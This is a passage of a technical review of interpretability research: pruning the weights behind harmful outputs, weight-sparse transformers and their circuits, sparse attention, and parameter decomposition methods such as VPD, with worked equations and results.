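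$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[W\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W}\right]$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful response. This is the same product of weight and gradient that moves the scores of a learned mask, but the method computes it once instead of at every step. A strongly negative score means that deleting the weight should make the harmful response less likely. The team also scored weights on ordinary instructions and protected those that mattered most for them.

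They then deleted 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8-billion-parameter model. An automatic grader rated how harmful and specific the models' answers were when the team used known methods to bypass their safety training. The ratings fell sharply in all three models, even when the team had also disabled the models' ability to refuse. With refusal disabled, the models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests after the deletion. For five other kinds of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%, depending on the attack and the model.

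Orgad and colleagues ran three controls:

- They deleted a random set with the same number of weights in each matrix and nearly the same distribution of sizes. This left both harmfulness and general abilities almost unchanged.
- They kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next-ranked ones. Harmfulness fell, but by less. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models.
- They used the same method to target factual knowledge. Factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together, so the method cannot isolate just any ability.

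The random control rules out the number and size of the deleted weights as the explanation. But this test is easy to pass, because most single weights in a large model barely matter. Comparison with the next-ranked weights is a harder test, and its result suggests that the relevant set has no sharp boundary, at least in Llama.

The models mostly kept their general abilities. They lost a few points on tests of factual recall and reasoning, and the largest drop was in following instructions. They also became more cautious. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models usually still answered such questions, but often apologised first.

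When the team got past the extra refusals, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though less well than before. On a five-point scale, explanation quality fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The ability to produce harmful content is therefore only partly separate from the ability to understand it. Further training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests the deletion had left most of the underlying knowledge in place.

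Deleting weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. The weights behind harmful answers were more clearly separate from those behind ordinary abilities in models that had gone through safety training. Among deletions that lowered factual accuracy by at most five percentage points, the best reduced harmful answers by 92% in the chat version of Llama and by 48% in the version without safety training. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3-7B, the separation was weak after training on example answers if refusals were disabled. It became strong at the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others. The team did not control the training, so it cannot say exactly what caused the change.

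These weights cannot run as a circuit by themselves. Deleting everything else makes the model collapse, because producing a harmful answer also requires general language abilities. The weights are also not confined to a few neighbouring layers. Five to seven consecutive layers were enough to reproduce the effect of deleting the weights behind refusal, but Orgad and colleagues found no comparably short stretch for harmful answers. They therefore claim that the weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, and say that they have not recovered the full mechanism.

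## Can a model be trained so that its circuits are easy to read?

Orgad and colleagues deleted tens of thousands of weights that affected harmful answers, but nobody can read such a set as a mechanism. Another approach is to train the model so that it ends up with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

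In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron has a weight for every channel (entry) of the residual stream vector, so the model can spread a concept over many channels without needing more connections. If each neuron connects to only a few channels, spreading a concept out uses up scarce connections. Leo Gao, the study's first author, adds in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing most weights also rules out interference weights, the accidental connections that make dense models hard to read.

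### Zeroing weights at every training step

Each training step starts with an ordinary update $\Delta W$ to every weight matrix $W$. The program then keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero:

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if its update is large enough to displace another. Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero, and $k$ usually falls to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The rule also covers the token embeddings. The program also zeroes about three quarters of the activations at most points in the model.

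One table stays dense and adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common word pairs.

For a model of fixed size, more zeros meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both.

### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must follow a variable with `.add` if the variable holds a set and with `+=` if it holds a string.

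They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

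The search learns a mask over nodes instead of weights, with a value $m_i$ of 0 or 1 for each. A removed node keeps its average activation over the training text, $\bar{x}_i$:

$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \min_m\; L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The team usually set a target loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

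Part of this difference may come from the team measuring circuit size mainly by the number of edges. In a dense model, almost every pair of nodes in neighbouring positions has a nonzero weight between them, so the dense circuit would have more edges even if both circuits had the same number of nodes.

The team had also tried activation patching in place of averages. Patching gave better scores but missed parts of the mechanism. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the search never finds the nodes that carry the name.

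### Closing a string

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of work on each. In the simplest, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Because the tokeniser joins an opening bracket to the quotation mark after it, the model sees `("` or `('` as a single token. The circuit works as follows:

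1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quote. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The opening quote has the largest key, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies the quote type to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

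The team checked the constant query on ordinary code as well as on the task. Fixing the query at one value everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, a researcher might be able to find the circuit from the weights without choosing a task first.

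### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. In simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates three residual channels, which a value channel in layer 2 adds up to make a bracket detector.
2. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is the average of the bracket detector over the text so far, and the model treats this as the nesting depth.
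3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a fixed score that absorbs its attention unless the tokens score higher. Only a nested list gives a large enough query to overcome the sink, and the head then raises the logit of `]]`.

This description suggests two ways to make the model fail. If the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after 10 tokens a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with a single bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier code comment raise the average, so they should make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

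Both predictions held in the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may average over brackets too, though other ways of counting could fail there as well.

The actual mechanism is more complicated than the simplified circuit. Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed to repeat the same computation, including some in the next attention layer, and rescaled the rest to compensate. The main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so this circuit would be difficult to trace without a task in mind.

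The circuit for the set-or-string task works in two steps, much like an induction head. In `current = set()`, one head copies the name *current* to the `set()` token. When *current* appears again, a later head matches the name and retrieves the type.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories, measuring circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, so the advantage does not depend on counting edges. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

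Drori then found four signs that the pruned circuits can differ from what the full model does:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori asked for *when* after sentences about a girl and *is* after sentences about a boy, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task of choosing *he* or *she* needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head attended strongly to the name in order to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.
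- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** Drori used a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave it a probability near zero, so they had found the wrong rule.

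The nonsense task shows that the problem with random networks affects weight-sparse models too.

An important difference in Drori's procedure is that it set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits. For the pronoun task, those circuits would have had about 100 nodes. The final layer normalisation may also have made the circuits less faithful. Pruning shrinks the residual-stream vector, so normalisation magnifies whatever the circuit writes. Fixing the scaling factor at its original value made the circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

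Drori objects to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training. The objection applies most directly to the 16-fold result, which relies on automatic pruning. The bracket-counting circuit has better support, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes on new inputs.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse version of GPT-2 small to compare with their own method, which factorises the weights of already trained models. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found in the sparse model had almost no effect on performance or even improved it. But this model kept about a third of its weights, so the result is only weak evidence about models that keep 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

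### Can anyone explain a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could say when a weight matters across all the text a model was trained on, not just on one task. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models and tested each weight in three steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
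2. Show the most affected passages to another language model, and ask for a short Python function that returns True where the weight matters. Collect 100 candidate functions.
3. Test each function *f* by restoring the weight only where *f* is True, and then only where it is False.

Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the original model's loss and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. $\mathrm{CE}_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where *f* is True, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where *f* is False. The two scores are

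$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on tokens where *f* is True leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and *f* is True on no more than half of the tokens. A function that picks half the tokens at random would score about 0.5 on both measures and fail.

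The strictest version of the test uses ten new samples of text. A weight passes only if its average score is above the threshold and clearly distinguishable from noise.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write *f* | Passes on one new sample | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
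| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Most of the dense models' passing explanations fail under stricter testing, so many of them fitted only the text used to write them. Pass rates also depend on which language model writes the functions. They varied by up to about 30 percentage points under a looser version of the test, but the order of the four models did not change.

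One weight in the code model matters almost exactly where the current token is *import* or *from*, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Functions of the current token alone did badly on this weight, with a best overall score of −0.98, but the best score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use the previous eight tokens.

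Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which make up about 98–99% of the weights. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a role that a test of nearby tokens cannot express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A weight that passes is also not fully explained, because the function describes when the weight matters but not what it computes.

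### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Zeros scattered through a matrix waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues think efficiency can improve, but that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match dense ones. This gap rules out using the method to build or fully explain the most advanced models.

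The team also could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in November 2026. More complex tasks might produce circuits too large for a person to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

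One possible way around the cost is to train a sparse model as a readable partner for an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, placed before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's residual stream $h^d_i$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts the sparse model's residual stream $h^s_i$ back. Besides the usual next-token loss, training rewards accurate conversion and penalises errors in hybrid runs that start in one model and finish in the other:

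$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\; S_{\ge i}(f_i(h^d_i))\big) \;+\; \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\; D_{\ge i}(g_i(h^s_i))\big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output, and $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ are the parts of the sparse and dense models from block *i* onwards.

A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model and use the decoder to make the matching change in the dense one. The team did this with a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a double-quoted string and calculated how the channel would differ for a single-quoted one. Converting that difference with the decoder and adding it to the dense model's activations sharply raised the model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In a similar experiment, they made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, as if the line began with *while* instead of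 *return*, but the effect was weaker.

These results suggest that the two four-layer models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways. They do not show that the dense model has the same circuit, because the training compares the models only between blocks, and the weights inside a block could reach the same result differently. The team suggests training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model.

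### Sparse neurons and sparse attention

Other researchers restrict the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at any token. Another language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its predicted next token, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

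Because this model's neurons are readable, Korznikov and colleagues could use them to check methods that learn features. They compared the vector each neuron writes with the closest vector each method found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, which supports the case for transcoders. But each neuron still has a full set of weights, so this kind of training doesn't make the connections easier to read.

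Attention can be made sparse after ordinary training, which takes much less compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added an on-off gate to each link between two tokens in an attention head. They then trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss below a limit. GPT-2 used 0.22% of its links after this training, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B used 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. This makes it easier to see which heads pass information between which tokens, but the weights inside each head remain dense.

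## Can the weights of an ordinary model be split into working parts?

Weight-sparse training produces a new model, but most models people want to explain already exist. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinarily trained model into parts that add up to the originals. The $2I$ example showed that one matrix can have several exact splits, so the sum alone cannot identify the parts a model uses. The other three requirements must narrow the choice: the model needs only a few parts for any one input, an experimenter can remove the unneeded parts in any combination, and each part is simple.

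Bushnaq and colleagues explain the rule about combinations with an example of a decomposition it excludes. For each training text, the decomposition has one part, a set of weights invented to give the right output on that text. One leftover part makes the parts sum to the model's weights. Each text's own part is enough to reproduce the output perfectly, but the result is a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. It breaks the rule because also switching on parts that belong to other texts would ruin the output.

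The rule also identifies parts whose effects cancel. If one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary for that input. With this rule, explanations of single inputs can also be combined. If the parts in set $S_1$ are necessary for one text and those in $S_2$ for another, a model containing both sets should still give the right output on both texts.

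### From gradient estimates to random masks

Braun and colleagues proposed the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each part was a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, then trained the *k* highest-scoring parts to reproduce the model's output on their own.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this method. First, every part takes as much memory as the whole model. Second, the researcher must choose *k* in advance, and the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings. Third, gradient estimates of importance are often poor.

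Their stochastic version saves memory by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents. It replaces *k* and the gradient scores with a learned causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 0 means removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means it has to stay. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes both changes in the output and large importances. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models tested, including two that the older method could not handle.

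*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic version to a two-layer model trained to do induction, with one attention head per layer. The method found the expected circuit. The query and key matrices in both layers and the value matrix in the first layer each needed one subcomponent. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because the head has to copy any of 128 different tokens and one direction cannot distinguish them all.

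### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Suppose 200 subcomponents are judged unnecessary for an input, but 100 of them each raise some logit by 0.1 and the other 100 each lower it by 0.1. Random masks typically change the logit by only about 0.4, because most of the changes cancel. Deleting only the 100 that lower it raises it by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they found permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

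Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains on masks chosen to do damage. At token position *t*, it replaces each weight matrix with

$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\,U_cV_c^\top, \qquad m_{t,c} = g_{t,c} + (1-g_{t,c})\,r_{t,c}$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is the causal importance of subcomponent *c* and $r_{t,c}$ is any number from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.6 thus allows masks between 0.6 and 1. The remainder $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_cV_c^\top$ always has an importance of 0, so the model must also work without it. Each training step does the following:

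1. Run the original model on a batch of text. A second network reads the inputs to all its weight matrices and predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every position.
2. Draw the values $r$ at random, run the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.
3. Take another set of values $r$, kept from the previous step, and adjust them by gradient ascent to increase the divergence.
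4. Update the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total loss.

The total loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

If $s_c$ is the sum of $g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ over all the positions in a batch, then the terms are, apart from constant factors:

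| Term | What it measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | divergence under masks chosen to increase it | parts removable in any combination |
| Random | divergence under random masks | parts removable in any combination |
| Importance | $\sum_c s_c$ | few parts per input |
| Frequency | $\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ | simple parts |
| Remainder | mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | parts that sum to the original weights |

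The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance term increasingly behaves like a count of the needed subcomponents. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated jobs. If one subcomponent is fully important at 1,000 positions, the frequency term is about 9,970. Splitting it into two that are fully important at 500 positions each lowers the total to about 8,970 and leaves the importance term unchanged.

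A search for harmful masks would be too strict if it could choose new masks for every text. The small pushes in the example above could be ordinary interference from superposition, which cancels out in normal use, so such a search might break even a correct decomposition. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply one set of masks to every text in a batch, so that the search has to find flaws that affect many texts.

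The method takes a lot of computation. For a language model with 67 million parameters, the reported settings imply an importance network of about 540 million parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training that network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of this four-layer model. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained in use. An average token position needed 205 of them, about 2%. The model's loss on new text depends on how the experimenter sets the masks:

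| What the model keeps | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each one multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 gives a model about as good as the original after 8% of its training, which is a large drop in performance for parts that are supposed to be sufficient. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the figure was 10% after one layer of GPT-4 was replaced with a sparse autoencoder.

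The decomposition withstands only a short search for harmful masks. The masked model's divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked model is much worse than uniform guessing. The search removes only subcomponents that the importance network marked as wholly or partly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues expect some such weakness because of interference, but they think a better decomposition could withstand much longer searches.

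Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second attention layer, one value subcomponent is active on *and*, *or* and *but*, and one key subcomponent is active on punctuation and line breaks. Another key subcomponent and a query subcomponent are important on more than 96% of tokens, and together they make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head in the layer that had a substantial amount of it. Listing previous-token heads separately would therefore divide a single mechanism into several.

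Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the number of parts depends on how many the method allows. When they raised the limit from half to four times its usual value, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, often by splitting one feature into several. But VPD did not find the same parts when the team repeated the decomposition from different random starts. The subcomponents' reading vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 with their closest matches, and their writing vectors 0.48. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 for individual layers. The team suggests that a network may have many equally valid decompositions rather than a unique list of mechanisms.

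### How the parts compare with transcoder features

Transcoders learn to imitate each MLP's output, while VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues first compared the two methods by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. It also did better under two other ways of counting, including one based on the number of active parameters.

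VPD's advantage disappeared when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final predictions. The best versions then did better than VPD, and one raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. When those trained on the original model's activations instead received activations containing errors from earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained with such errors did badly without them, which suggests that they had learned to correct one another's mistakes.

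VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all these conditions. Its advantage is therefore that the increase varies little, which fits the claim that its parts are pieces of the original computation. With another language model as judge, its subcomponents were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided the team ignored importances of 0.1 or less. Transcoders trained on the final predictions had less coherent features.

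### Why *her* follows *princess lost*

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586 after *lost*. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that this prediction needs, again using both random and harmful masks. They found 150 and calculated the influence of each on later ones with gradients. The strongest effects on *her* came through two routes:

- MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to *princess* and pass on information about femaleness. A value subcomponent in the last attention layer reads it, and an output subcomponent adds it at *lost*, raising the logit of *her*. The queries and keys involved are active on nearly every token, so this is general previous-token copying.
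- MLP subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb *lost* and raise the logits of pronouns that could follow it.

Deleting the first route's output subcomponent from the original model changed the model's top prediction to *his*. The prompt "The prince lost his crown" gave a similar circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first circuit.

The team then repeated the search without random or harmful masks and found only six subcomponents, nearly all from the same two routes. These six alone gave *her* a probability of 0.895, and they also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when a search could switch on any combination of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the larger circuit. The six subcomponents can produce *her*, but they do not include those that suppress other predictions.

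Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers learn masks without a harmful search, as in much of the work on subnetworks. Their larger circuit has a related weakness. When it runs alone, it gives *her* a probability of 1.000, far above the full model's 0.586, because the search rewarded a high probability for *her* rather than agreement with the full model. The arrows between its subcomponents show only how strongly one influenced another on this prompt, and the model's output can't be calculated from them.

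### Editing one subcomponent by hand

A subcomponent has one reading direction and one writing direction, so a researcher can change what it writes without changing when it responds. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in an MLP of the third layer that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction so that it would make the model predict *o*, turning every emoticon into a surprised face:

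$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V_c^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of *o*, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because $V_c\cdot x$ is negative when this subcomponent responds to an emoticon.

The edit worked, and the team compared it with LoRA, a standard way of training a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The team had picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The experiment shows that a model can be edited by changing a subcomponent whose role is understood, but so far ordinary training works better when enough examples are available.

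### Decomposing only what a task needs

One way to reduce the computation is to explain only a few inputs. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the right sport much less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer. Christensen and Smith suggest that the first MLP may store these facts, but they also cite work showing that editing one part of a model can change a fact even if the fact is not stored there.

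Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that a few sentences cover only some directions in activation space, so the subcomponents can take arbitrary values in the other directions and have unpredictable effects on other text. Their targeted method trains on two streams of text. On the target text, the subcomponents must reproduce the predictions however much of the remainder a search removes. On ordinary text, the remainder is always present, and subcomponents that the text doesn't need must not harm the predictions. The importance penalty applies to both streams, so mechanisms that the target never uses move into the remainder.

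After checks on toy models and two short prompts, they applied the method to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using the same model as Bushnaq and colleagues. The method took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on the other programming languages and English text they tested. On English it tended to repeat *the*. The subcomponents therefore hold much of what the model needs for CSS, though 0.6 is still a noticeable difference.

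A stricter test used a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. In Python code, *import numpy as* usually continues with *np*, and *import pandas as* with *pd*. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents for these two phrases. Removing the subcomponents specific to one phrase erased that phrase's completion and barely affected other text. When they decomposed the phrases without ordinary text alongside them, removing the subcomponents caused heavy side effects.

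They then swapped the writing directions within two pairs of subcomponents and rescaled them. The model completed *import numpy as* with *pd* and *import pandas as* with *np*, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They had chosen the pairs in advance and tried no others. This is better evidence than a successful deletion, because the training did not reward parts for still working after a swap. But these are short memorised phrases, and a fact stored in several places could be harder to find. If one copy is enough to reproduce the output, the decomposition can leave the others in the remainder.

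### Weight parts tied to activation features

Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits a model into parts that rebuild its gradients rather than its weights. As Christensen and Smith describe it, the method first calculates a gradient for each input, which is how a measure of the output changes with each weight. It then looks for directions in parameter space such that each gradient can be rebuilt from only a few of them. These directions can have a rank above one, so a single part can hold a more complex mechanism than a subcomponent can.

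Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, think that VPD scales badly because it learns about every matrix through the model's final output. Their activation-supported decomposition trains each matrix's parts to reproduce that matrix's own output. It also pairs each part with one feature, as a sparse autoencoder would learn it, and uses the part only when the feature is active:

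$$\hat y_t = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_{t,c}>0]\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c, \qquad \min\;\|y_t-\hat y_t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r_t-d(s_t)\|^2$$

The matrix receives $x_t$ and outputs $y_t$. The numbers $s_{t,c}$ are the feature activations, from which a decoder *d* must rebuild the residual stream $r_t$. The method drops two of the original requirements, that the parts sum to the weights and that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both and found mixed or harmful effects on their measures.

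They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. For the first measure, they gave another language model five texts, four of which activated a part, and asked it to pick the one that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.20. For the second, they deleted the parts most closely linked to one feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means that deleting random parts would confine the effect equally well.

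| Measure | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intruder | Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Confining an edit | Activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD did badly throughout, but the editing test favours methods that learn from activations, because it scores each edit using activation features. A transcoder matched or beat the new method in several cases. Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, in which the same vector determines when a part is active and what it reads.

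They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for indirect object identification. To find connections between parts, they used the score

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_{c_2}\,e_{c_1}\big]\,(u_{c_1}\cdot v_{c_2})$$

where $e_{c_1}$ is how strongly the earlier part writes and $g_{c_2}$ is 1 if the later part is in use and 0 otherwise. The score is large when the two parts are often in use together and one writes in the direction that the other reads.

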